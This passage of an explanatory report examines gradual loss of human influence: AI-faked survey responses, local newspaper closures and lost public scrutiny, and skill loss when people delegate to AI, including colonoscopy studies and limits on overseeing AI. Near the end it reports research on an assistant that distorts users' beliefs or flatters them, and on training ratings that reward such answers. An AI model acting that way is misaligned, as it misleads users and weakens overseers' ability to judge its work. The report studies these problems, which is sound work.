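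Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and mixes up different risks. The journal that published his paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, the platform with the lowest failure rate in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, and another used to advise it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* lends some independent support to their caution about his claims. It describes a global trade in which people fake survey answers for money, and some apparent bots turned out to be these people.

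Surveys with open links are the most exposed to false answers. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot care survey for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had written most of them. They noticed because the increase was so large, whereas 50 false answers in a poll of 1,600 would be much harder to spot.

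### Whether bad data leads to worse data

The fear is that falling response rates could reinforce themselves. When fewer people answer a survey, its figures get worse. After relying on a few bad numbers, businesses and officials begin to ignore it. Legislators then see less reason to pay for it, and the people it contacts see less reason to respond.

Farm statistics may be an example. Yarrow (2026) reports in *USDA data shortcomings create 'circular problem' for farmers* that the US Agriculture Department's annual March survey of planting plans got a response rate of 37.6 percent, the lowest ever, which raised questions about whether farmers still trust the data. A farmer who thinks a bad forecast cost him money may well not answer the next survey, which will make the next forecast a little worse.

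Low response to labor surveys clearly damaged the British figures, but there is much less evidence that poor figures cause people to stop responding. BLS says the main reasons for nonresponse are worries about privacy, difficulty reaching people, and people being unavailable, none of which requires a loss of trust in the unemployment rate. Brookings notes that surveys outside government have the same difficulties.

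Funding for surveys has increased in some cases and been constrained in others. The British breakdown led to more interviewers and better incentives, an example of balancing feedback. In the United States, a Senate committee worried about declining response asked for a plan, which became BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). The Census Bureau scheduled a field test for July to October 2026, according to The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026), and households are supposed to be able to respond online from 2027. But officials told GAO that funding constraints may delay this.

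So the decline seems to come largely from causes outside the loop, and determined effort can partly reverse it. But AI could make the survey more biased if people who lose work to AI are more likely to drop out of it, as unemployed people in Britain already are to a small extent. The bias would then grow when accurate figures matter most.

### Whether other data can replace surveys

Much information about work exists without any survey. Employers report wages to tax authorities, and the insurance records that BLS uses cover about 97 percent of US employment, while its employer survey covers 26 percent. These records are far better than any questionnaire for counting employees, but they can be slow. BLS made its final comparison of the July 2023 employment figure with them a year and a half later. British payroll tax data arrive faster, and the ONS already advises people to use them alongside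 the survey.

The harder problem is that the records leave out information needed to measure unemployment. They can show that a woman's wages stopped in March, but not whether she is looking for work, has retired, is caring for her mother or is cleaning houses for cash. She would count as unemployed if she were looking for work, and someone has to ask her whether she is.

A British example shows how the two sources depend on each other. The Productivity Institute's *Q2 2026* reported early estimates, which use payroll data, that output per worker rose by 0.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026 while output per hour fell by 0.8 percent. Both estimates could be right if people worked longer hours. Checking that requires a reliable figure for hours, but the interviewing error in May had affected that figure.

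It also matters who controls the data. In the United States, state agencies hold the insurance records and private companies hold much of the payroll data. A company can raise its price, change its methods or stop sharing the data, and it may have no duty to explain why. The companies that sell AI own the most detailed records of which tasks people give it, and they decide what to publish.

AI tools could fill some gaps by estimating missing answers or predicting unemployment from job advertisements, but statisticians would still need real answers to check the predictions against. A model trained on data from years when laid-off paralegals soon found other work would probably predict the same next time, even if it were no longer true, and without a survey nobody would find the error. Tax records and AI are therefore better used to get more out of a smaller survey than to replace it. BLS,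 for example, has studied using tax records to improve its survey weights.

### Measuring human influence

Even a perfect labor force survey wouldn't measure disempowerment. A loan officer who used to decide on applications and now approves whatever an AI system recommends still counts as employed, with the same hours and pay. The unemployment rate wouldn't change if every loan officer in the country were in her position. There is no established official measure of how much influence people have over the economy, the state or culture.

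Kulveit and colleagues suggest what such measures might include:

- **Economy:** AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision.
- **Culture:** the share of widely consumed content that people rather than AI created, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are.
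- **Politics:** the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

They also want early warnings of dangerous feedback between these areas, for example by tracking AI's part in lobbying.

Most of these proposed measures would be hard to turn into survey questions. If a manager reads an AI system's recommendation for two minutes and signs it, somebody has to judge whether she or the system made the decision. Companies would have to report the answer themselves, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have reason to say the manager decided. Complex legislation wouldn't by itself show AI's influence, because legislation was complicated long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems have no outside reference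 point to measure against, and they leave open how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

Rough measures could still be useful if statisticians repeated them the same way for long enough. The Current Population Survey has supplied the official US unemployment figures since 1942, so an economist can compare a bad year with decades of others. If statisticians didn't start counting corporate decisions made by AI until 2035, their count couldn't show how many corporate decisions people had made in 2025.

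## Public scrutiny: what is lost when local news closes

National statistics rarely show what the officials of one town are doing with its money. The leaders of Bell, California, gave themselves raises at public meetings that no reporter attended. By 2010, when the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story, the city manager was earning $787,637 a year, up from $72,000 (Shelton, 2026, *Why Local News Still Matters*). Prosecutors charged officials with misappropriating at least $5.5 million, and the manager received a 12-year prison sentence.

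### Accountability journalism and the supply of information

In accountability journalism, reporters check what powerful people and organizations do by attending their meetings, reading their records and asking them questions. This work produces only a small part of the information people receive. A town can have no reporter at its council meetings even if it has a busy Facebook group, a television station that covers car crashes and a website that reprints press releases.

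When the journalist Molly Parker began covering the federal courthouse in Benton, Illinois, in 2026, the staff could hardly recall when anyone from the local press had last sat in on a case, according to NPR Illinois' *Southern Illinois Source injects hope into dragging downstate news landscape* (2026). The article also describes "ghost newspapers", which still publish but employ no journalists.

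Meanwhile, content has become cheaper to produce. Shelton cites NewsGuard, a firm that rates news sites, which counted more than 3,000 sites that publish mostly AI-generated material, over twice as many as a year earlier. Muck Rack and Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) analyzed 4.2 million articles from the first three months of 2026. In 77 percent of US counties, it found no article about education that mentioned a local community by name. Crime took up a larger share of coverage where reporters were scarce, perhaps because a police statement is quicker to turn into a story than a school budget. Rebuild Local News campaigns for public support for journalism, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but it has published the full dataset.

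### How much has closed

The Medill Local News Initiative, a research group at Northwestern University, tracks news outlets in every US county. Its *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that 170 newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026, or nearly three a week. About 5,400 remain, compared with nearly 9,000 in 2004. The group calls a county a news desert if it has no locally based source of professional news. There are now 238 news deserts, 26 more than a year earlier. That is the largest annual increase in at least five years.

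Closures are an imperfect guide to lost scrutiny because a paper can lose most of its reporters and stay open. The Southern Illinoisan has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Employment figures matter more than closures. The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, reported from Medill's 2025 study that US newspapers employed about 365,460 people in 2005 and 91,550 two decades later. Most of them aren't journalists. By the same report's figures, only 29 percent of nearly 42,000 working journalists, or about 12,000, are at newspapers. Preliminary federal data cited in *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* show that newspaper employment fell by another 8 percent that year, to 78,800.

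Muck Rack and Rebuild Local News estimate that the United States has the equivalent of 7.8 local journalists for every 100,000 residents, down from about 40 in 2002. At those rates, a city of 50,000 would have gone from about 20 local journalists to about four.

The causes are mostly commercial. Print advertising is still shrinking, the price of newsprint rose by nearly 18 percent in a year, and many owners retire without finding a buyer. Investment firms owned few of the papers that closed recently, though they have a reputation for gutting the ones they buy. Of the 136 closed papers in Medill's 2025 report, half belonged to independent companies that owned five or fewer, and only eight belonged to investment firms, according to Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025).

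### What a closure costs a town

Researchers can't simply compare towns with and without a newspaper, because news deserts tend to be poorer and more rural, as WTTW News' *Local News Deserts Rose to Record Levels* (2025) notes. If a factory shuts, a town loses both advertisers and taxpayers, so its newspaper may close and its finances may worsen without either causing the other.

Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness*, separated the effect of newspaper closures from regional economic changes by comparing counties that lost a newspaper with neighboring counties that didn't, since neighbors share most of the regional economy. If the interest rate on a county's new bonds rose by 0.20 percentage points after its paper closed, and the rate in the neighboring county rose by 0.12 points, they would attribute only the remaining 0.08 points to the closure.

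After a local newspaper closed, the local government's borrowing rate rose by an estimated 5 to 11 basis points (0.05 to 0.11 percentage points), which cost it about $650,000 per bond issue. Such a small increase adds up because the sums are large and the loans are long. For example, a city that borrows $50 million for 15 years at an extra 8.6 basis points pays $43,000 more each year, or $645,000 in all.

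Gao and colleagues argue that lenders charge more because nobody is watching how the government handles its money. As evidence, they cite findings that closures were associated with higher government wages and larger deficits. Governments also became more likely to refinance bonds early at high cost, and to sell bonds by negotiating with a chosen bank instead of having banks compete. Brookings' *How closures of local newspaper increase local government borrowing costs* adds that local papers mattered most in states with poor governance, and that online media weren't a sufficient substitute.

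This is good evidence, though the comparison can't rule out every other explanation. A county might have had a problem its neighbor didn't share, such as a badly run government that drove away businesses. The results also come from closures before 2018. Many of the papers closing now are small weeklies that may have had few reporters left, so their closing could have a smaller effect.

Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* uses these results to estimate a national cost. It combines municipal borrowing figures with the share of each state's population living in a news desert and a premium of 8.6 basis points. The resulting estimate of $1.1 billion a year is extrapolated from the earlier study and doesn't independently confirm its findings. It assumes that the average effect of a closure lasts indefinitely and is the same everywhere.

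### Politicians, companies and corruption

Snyder and Strömberg (2010), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, studied local coverage without relying on newspaper closures. They compared places by how closely newspaper markets matched congressional districts. If nearly all of a paper's readers live in one district, it has good reason to cover that district's representative. If they are spread over five districts, each representative gets less attention. The match has little to do with a town's economy, because newspapers sell wherever they can find readers nearby, while politicians draw districts for other reasons. Where the match was poor, voters were less likely to know their representative's name, representatives did less for their districts, and federal spending there was lower.

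Scrutiny seems to affect companies too. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) studied local facilities of publicly listed companies. After a newspaper closed, nearby facilities broke the rules more often and incurred larger penalties. Government agencies were still inspecting facilities and imposing these penalties, so the press had apparently deterred some violations that official inspection alone did not.

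Shelton summarizes a 2024 study by Ted Matherly and Brad Greenwood, which found that federal corruption charges rose after local newspapers closed. The rise probably reflects more corruption rather than prosecutors looking harder, because a closure should, if anything, reduce the tips they get from published stories. Prosecutors also became more likely to offer plea deals, which spare officials a public trial, so residents hear less of the evidence. Greenwood described the effect of online-only outlets in preventing corruption as "negligible".

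Elections may also become less competitive. Shelton cites a study of California cities that found less competition for mayor where newspapers had cut their newsroom staff more sharply. The study has the advantage of measuring the number of reporters, and many of its papers were still open. But a declining city might lose both its reporters and its ambitious politicians, so the evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence on borrowing costs.

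A change in Florida law made it possible to study the loss of public notices from newspapers without any newspaper closing. The state let local governments post notices of hearings, zoning changes and elections on county websites instead. After the notices disappeared from the papers, researchers from Yale, Texas A&M and the business school INSEAD found no measurable increase in visits to the websites, Shelton reports. Attendance at meetings fell, and the number of commercial zoning permits rose. More permits aren't necessarily bad for a town, which may need the shops, but residents had less say over them, even though the information was still public and arguably easier to find.

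### AI answers and newspapers' traffic

AI could weaken local reporting by answering readers' questions directly. If someone asks a search engine whether the school board voted to close a school and gets an AI-generated answer, they may never open the newspaper's article. The paper paid for the reporting but loses the advertising revenue and the chance to sell a subscription.

Traffic to newspaper websites has fallen. Monthly page views at the 100 largest US newspapers dropped by more than 45 percent between 2021 and 2025, and rose at only 11 of them, according to data from the measurement firm Comscore reported in Media Confidential's *State of Local News 2025* (2025). *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), Medill's announcement reprinted in Editor & Publisher, reports a 50 percent drop in traffic to local newspapers' sites.

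Comscore doesn't publish newspapers, so it has less reason than they do to exaggerate the decline. But page views don't show why traffic fell. The period begins before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so AI answers can't explain all of the decline. Social media and paywalls may have contributed, as may the papers' own staff cuts, since a newsroom with half as many reporters publishes fewer stories.

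Publishers' explanations deserve more caution. Pew Research Center's *McClatchy turns to AI after local newspaper layoffs* reports that McClatchy, which owns the Miami Herald and the Kansas City Star, told employees its business model was no longer sustainable, citing lower traffic and fewer paid subscribers. McClatchy may well have lost readers, but a company that has just laid people off has reason to blame the market. Publishers who want AI companies to pay them also benefit from high estimates of the damage, while search companies benefit from low ones.

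A better test would compare similar searches with and without an AI answer, then measure how many subscriptions newspapers lose because of the lost clicks. Search companies hold most of the records needed for the comparison, and publishers hold the subscription records. Until someone outside both industries can combine them, AI's share of the decline in newspapers' income will remain uncertain.

### Whether the loss hides itself

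Medill lists data centers among the pressing issues in the Illinois communities that have become news deserts. If a county board there votes on a tax break for a data center and no reporter attends, residents may hear about it only when construction starts. By then, the contract may limit what the next board can change.

Most of the other effects are even less visible. Tax bills don't show the extra interest a county pays because its newspaper closed. Residents pay slightly more or get slightly less, and have no reason to connect this with the closure of a paper they may have stopped reading years earlier. The closure also removed the organization most likely to tell them that attendance at public meetings has fallen or that the county now pays more to borrow.

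About half of people in news deserts rely on other sources, such as social media feeds, influencers and gossip, according to a survey in Medill Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025). National news doesn't fill the gap. Jianing Li and Michael Wagner studied 2,063 news consumers in 295 counties and found that people without a local paper also read less mainstream national news and more partisan news, according to Kent Reporter's *When newspapers go, partisanship grows and lies are believed* (2026).

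So a loss of scrutiny can make further losses of influence harder to notice. It is less clear that those further losses cause more newspapers to close, as they would have to for the loop to reinforce itself. Higher borrowing costs, for example, don't raise the price of newsprint or make an owner retire. Residents who have lived without a paper for ten years may be harder to persuade to subscribe to a new one, and Medill's 2026 report says that in small and less affluent counties, news that disappears "stays gone". This is evidence that the damage lasts, but it doesn't show that losses of influence lead to more closures.

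The closures are also well documented nationally. Researchers count them every year, and the count has helped raise a great deal of money.

### What has replaced the lost reporters

Press Forward, a nonprofit that started in 2023, has invested nearly $600 million in journalism, about two years ahead of schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As local news deserts grow, nonprofit invests nearly $600 million in journalism* (2026). Its funders grew from 22 to 144. Medill counted 75 new outlets in the past year, but more than two newspapers closed for each one that opened.

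Counting outlets can understate what the new ones do, since one new newsroom may be worth more than a few ghost newspapers. The Baltimore Banner, which opened in 2022, has 100 journalists and 82,000 paying subscribers. The nonprofit Connecticut Mirror began in 2010 with two journalists, because fewer and fewer reporters were covering the state government, and now has a news staff of 20. It and the investigative newsroom ProPublica spent about two years examining a law that let towing companies sell some people's cars after 15 days. The state changed the law, and the series won a 2026 Pulitzer Prize, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

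The Medill Local News Initiative found in 2025 that digital outlets cluster in metropolitan areas and don't come close to replacing the newspapers and jobs lost. Baltimore, for example, still has the Baltimore Sun as well as the digital Baltimore Banner. In southern Illinois, five counties became news deserts in the summer of 2026. The replacement there is Southern Illinois Source, a new nonprofit that began with a $100,000 grant and will employ students and freelancers.

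Public money could also support local news. Six states provided more than $129 million for local reporting from 2020 to 2025, according to Rebuild Local News. Illinois introduced the country's first refundable tax credit for employing local journalists, which paid out over $4 million and supported more than 260 jobs at 120 outlets. That is roughly $15,000 a job, so most of the pay must have come from other income, and some of those jobs would probably have existed anyway. Illinois also lost 30 newspapers between July 2025 and August 2026, more than any other state. It might have lost more without the credit, which clearly wasn't enough to stop the decline.

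Subsidies also carry a political risk. A government that pays for reporting can threaten to stop, and some governments have used this pressure to gain control of national media. Public radio is the only news source in nine US counties, according to PRSA's *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds* (2025), and it now faces federal funding cuts. A tax credit with a fixed formula gives officials less room to punish a particular newsroom than a grant they must approve each year.

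AI tools might let the remaining reporters cover more. A program could transcribe a four-hour council meeting that no journalist attended, or compare this year's budget with last year's, so Shelton goes too far in arguing that AI can only repeat what someone has already reported. If Bell's records had been accurate and online, such a program might have flagged the manager's salary. Someone would still have had to check the figure, ask the manager about it and publish the answer, and residents would have had to believe what they read. In a 2025 Pew survey, 56 percent of Americans said they would be less confident in an article if they learned AI had been used in it, while 7 percent said they would be more confident.

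The effect on scrutiny also depends on what publishers do with the time AI saves. An editor could assign a reporter to cover the courthouse again, or the owner could run the paper with fewer reporters. McClatchy adopted what it calls an "AI-native operating model" after cutting staff, and its use of AI has led to disputes with its reporters. It is too early to say whether its papers will cover more meetings as a result.

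## Expertise: skills lost through delegation and the ability to oversee AI

People can check an AI system's work only if they know something about that work, and most skills fade without practice. Handing a task to AI could therefore make it harder to notice when the AI does it badly. The evidence is mixed and depends heavily on which skill people stop using and whether anyone measures the results.

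### Lost skills, missing skills and specialization

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. A lawyer who drafted contracts for 20 years and then let an AI system draft them for the next five years may have become worse at spotting a bad clause. A colleague who joined her firm last year and has always used the system isn't deskilled, because he never learned to draft a contract. She might recover after a few weeks of practice, but he would need years of training from someone who still knows how to draft. His lack of skill is also harder to detect because, unlike her, he has no earlier unaided work for researchers to compare with his current work.

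Giving up a skill can be sensible. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They don't count this as disempowering because, in their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

That is a reasonable test for one person, but a society also needs people who can tell when GPS is wrong. Most drivers can safely forget how to navigate by the stars if enough specialists stay in practice and other people listen to them.

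### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong.

An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill deteriorates without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a computer run the plant may perform like a beginner. But operators have to take over mainly when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than usual. They also have to act without knowing what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but a sudden failure leaves no time to do so.

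Watching the computer is also difficult, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

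Bainbridge's strongest point is that when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She called overseeing such a computer an "impossible task".

She also worried about the next generation of operators. Those monitoring automated plants in 1983 had learned by running them manually, but their successors wouldn't have that experience. A plant could therefore run well for years while relying on skills that nobody was learning any more. She suggested letting operators take control for a short time in each shift or practice on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so operators would also need general problem-solving strategies. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least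 practice, though a manager looking for savings could easily conclude the opposite.

### Colonoscopy: a decline in Poland but not in Norway

Colonoscopy is a good test of Bainbridge's argument because doctors already record how often they find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one. AI systems help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

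Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

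Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made these doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. The doctors probably didn't forget within three months what an adenoma looks like, since each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If these patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen without any loss of skill. The results with AI fit this explanation. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. Detection also fell most at the centers that started with the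 highest rates, as it would if their earlier results had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, used a different design. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Pedersen and colleagues counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so only the changes within each row of this table are comparable:

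| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28.3 to roughly 23 percent, almost as large as the fall in Poland. AI had also made no measurable difference to their detection rate, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

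The timing may explain the different results. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore think the loss may be temporary. If they are right, a hospital could restore its doctors' performance by turning the system off for a while, which would be much faster than the relearning in the model by Park and colleagues.

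A third study also found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one center for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who were good at finding adenomas improved even without AI, and weaker ones stayed about the same. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and the research team included developers of the AI system.

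A decline in doctors' unaided skill would not necessarily harm patients, because a doctor who has become a little worse without AI may still find more growths with it. In one randomized trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a gain in a much larger study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' facilities. The lost skill matters when the system is unavailable or misses a growth.

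Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". If AI watches for polyps, doctors can focus more on exposing the whole surface of the colon and deciding what to do about the growths they find. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, with separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for better trials.

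There is less evidence on skills that doctors never learn. In the same exchange of letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that trainees may wait for the AI to mark something and never learn to search systematically. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did at least as well after using AI as before, but they had gained well over a year of experience by then, which could have hidden a harmful effect. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. None of the three studies followed trainees who had learned with AI from their first day.

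### Delegating personal judgments

People also use AI to decide what to believe and how to treat others. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this situational disempowerment, which is narrower than a population's loss of influence over its economy or government.

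Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

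These figures measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. The researchers also found signs of actual harm, such as people who sent messages written by Claude and later said the words weren't really theirs. Clear signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations, but others may have regretted what they did without returning to tell Claude.

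In one pattern the study describes, people repeatedly asked AI for the exact words to send to a romantic interest, sometimes across more than 100 exchanges in one conversation, and came straight back for the next reply. Someone who does this for years may never learn to handle a difficult conversation alone. The study doesn't measure deskilling, since a person can let AI write a dishonest message and still be able to write an honest one. Measuring it would require following the same people over time, ideally including periods without AI.

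Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. People may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started giving feedback.

### A model of knowledge collapse

A community may lose knowledge that its members depend on, even if each of them has good reason to delegate. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of how this could happen.

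In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge that a community shares and specific knowledge about one's own situation. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a plain-language brief on the model, gives the example of an investor who needs to know how stocks differ from government bonds, but also how much risk she can tolerate and when she will need the money. People usually gain both kinds of knowledge together, and a little of what they learn adds to the community's shared knowledge.

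Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman studies investments for ten hours and gains $300 by making better decisions. She also writes a clear explanation online that is worth $1 to each of 500 strangers. Now an AI adviser gives her most of the benefit without the study, so ten hours of study would gain her only another $50, and she sensibly stops. The strangers lose $500 in total, which she had no reason to consider.

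The loss can then reinforce itself. General knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation make each other more useful, so as the shared stock of general knowledge shrinks, people gain less from learning about their own situation, and fewer of them make the effort. If people readily reduce their effort and the AI's advice is accurate enough, the economy in the model can tip into a stable state in which general knowledge eventually disappears, even though everyone still receives good personal advice. Beyond a certain point, more accurate AI can therefore make people worse off.

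Stone Center draws a drastic policy from this: a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, meaning AI that acts on people's behalf, to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Governments would find such a cap hard to set and harder to defend to a patient who wanted the best available diagnosis. In the model, better ways of sharing what people know always raise welfare and make collapse less likely, so libraries, open research and public forums seem a better place to start.

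The model's main weakness is its simplicity. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that it consists of identical groups of people who each choose one level of effort, with no overlap between generations and no differences in what people want. In a real community, older people can teach younger ones, and some people study a subject because they love it. Robbins argues that including older people who teach would change the model's main results on stability. Park and colleagues' simulations also suggest that differences between people matter, since average skill held up better when people differed in how much they used AI.

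The results would also change if AI systems added reliable general knowledge. Some knowledge also lasts a long time without much new effort. A statistics textbook from 1990 is still mostly right, though a guide to the job market from that year is not. Acemoglu and colleagues issued the work as a working paper without peer review, and the collapse it describes is a theoretical possibility rather than an observed event.

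AI's effect on human learning also depends on how the AI is designed. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models systems that pool what people know. Local systems trained on data about a particular place or topic improve learning in every setting the paper considers. Replacing them with one global system makes people worse at learning at least one thing they need to know. By this account, a country that relied on a single AI model for farming, medicine and law would face a greater risk to its people's learning than one that used many specialized systems.

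### Hartzog and Silbey's case against AI in institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) argue that AI systems harm the rule of law, universities and the press by eroding expertise, short-circuiting decisions and isolating people. Institutions adapt when people inside them take intellectual risks and challenge the status quo. If AI removes the opportunities to do this, an institution may lose the ability to correct itself even if it keeps its building, budget and name.

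They think the design of AI systems is fundamentally incompatible with civic institutions, even when people use the systems as intended, as Hendrix (2026) explains in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*. They call current AI "a death sentence for civic institutions".

Sympathetic readers have reservations too. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the article but says its argument applies to current approaches, not to every possible kind of AI. Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend recent work, warns that even people who dislike AI may find a lot to disagree with.

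The evidence from colonoscopy also counts against such a sweeping conclusion. AI improved detection in several studies, and doctors in Norway showed no clear loss of skill afterward. Hartzog and Silbey describe the ability to adapt as the great strength of institutions, so they need to explain why a hospital or court couldn't adapt to AI by changing when and how its staff use it. Their argument is most convincing for institutions that exist partly to make people deliberate together. For example, a jury that accepted an AI system's verdict might reach the right answer but fail to do its job because its members hadn't deliberated.

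### Whether people can still oversee AI

People who delegate work to AI could lose the skill to judge that work, so they would miss the AI's errors and delegate even more. This feedback loop would matter most, but some of its steps are better supported by evidence than others.

People often misjudge when to trust an AI system, and supervisors who do so add little safety. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, an early model by today's standards, scored 76 percent, those without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 92 percent. The doctors with access to GPT-4 often failed to use its better answers. In another trial, doctors trained in using AI still followed its advice when it was wrong.

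But neither trial shows that using AI had made these doctors worse judges. They may have found the task difficult from the start. In that case, oversight would be weak even if delegation eroded no skills, and preserving people's existing skills wouldn't be enough to fix it.

Individual skill is not enough to detect every failure either. Sánchez also describes a system for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that was already in use when an independent study tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Even a skilled doctor who sees one patient at a time may never notice such a weakness, because it appears only when someone compares many predictions with the patients' outcomes. Oversight therefore also needs records, statisticians and permission to publish embarrassing results.

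Companies may add to this loop when they train their next model on user ratings, because this can reward behavior that weakens users' judgment. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The researchers also tested a program that scores possible answers during training. Developers had built it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering answer.

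This resembles the proposed loop in which tired supervisors approve plans because the plans read well. Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to approve of these conversations, which supports the first half of the loop. They don't show that training on the approvals caused the increase over time. Companies now use other training methods alongside ratings, and some users may want to defer to someone else.

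The study also shows how difficult it is to measure AI's effects. Nobody could read 1.5 million private conversations, so one Claude model filtered them and another rated how serious the problems were. In a test, more than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating of "moderate" for a severe case would fall within that margin. The filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. If the models share a blind spot with the assistant they are checking, only the small sample rated by people can reveal it.

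Human judgment limits how well AI can check other AI. Most people can recognize when a chatbot has encouraged a delusion, but far fewer can judge a long piece of technical work, and they may need weeks to do it. As AI systems take on harder tasks, evaluators will need more of the experts whose skills delegation might weaken. Outsiders also need access to the data. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave the models, but Anthropic holds the conversations, so another team can't simply repeat the analysis.

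Encouragingly, concern about lost judgment has in some cases led people to examine it more closely, which is balancing feedback. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned about deskilling in 2019, before the Polish centers had installed their system. The Norwegian team began its study in 2021, four years before the Polish results appeared. Doctors now have practical suggestions, such as regular sessions without AI. Anthropic's researchers also looked for harm in their own company's product and published what they found.

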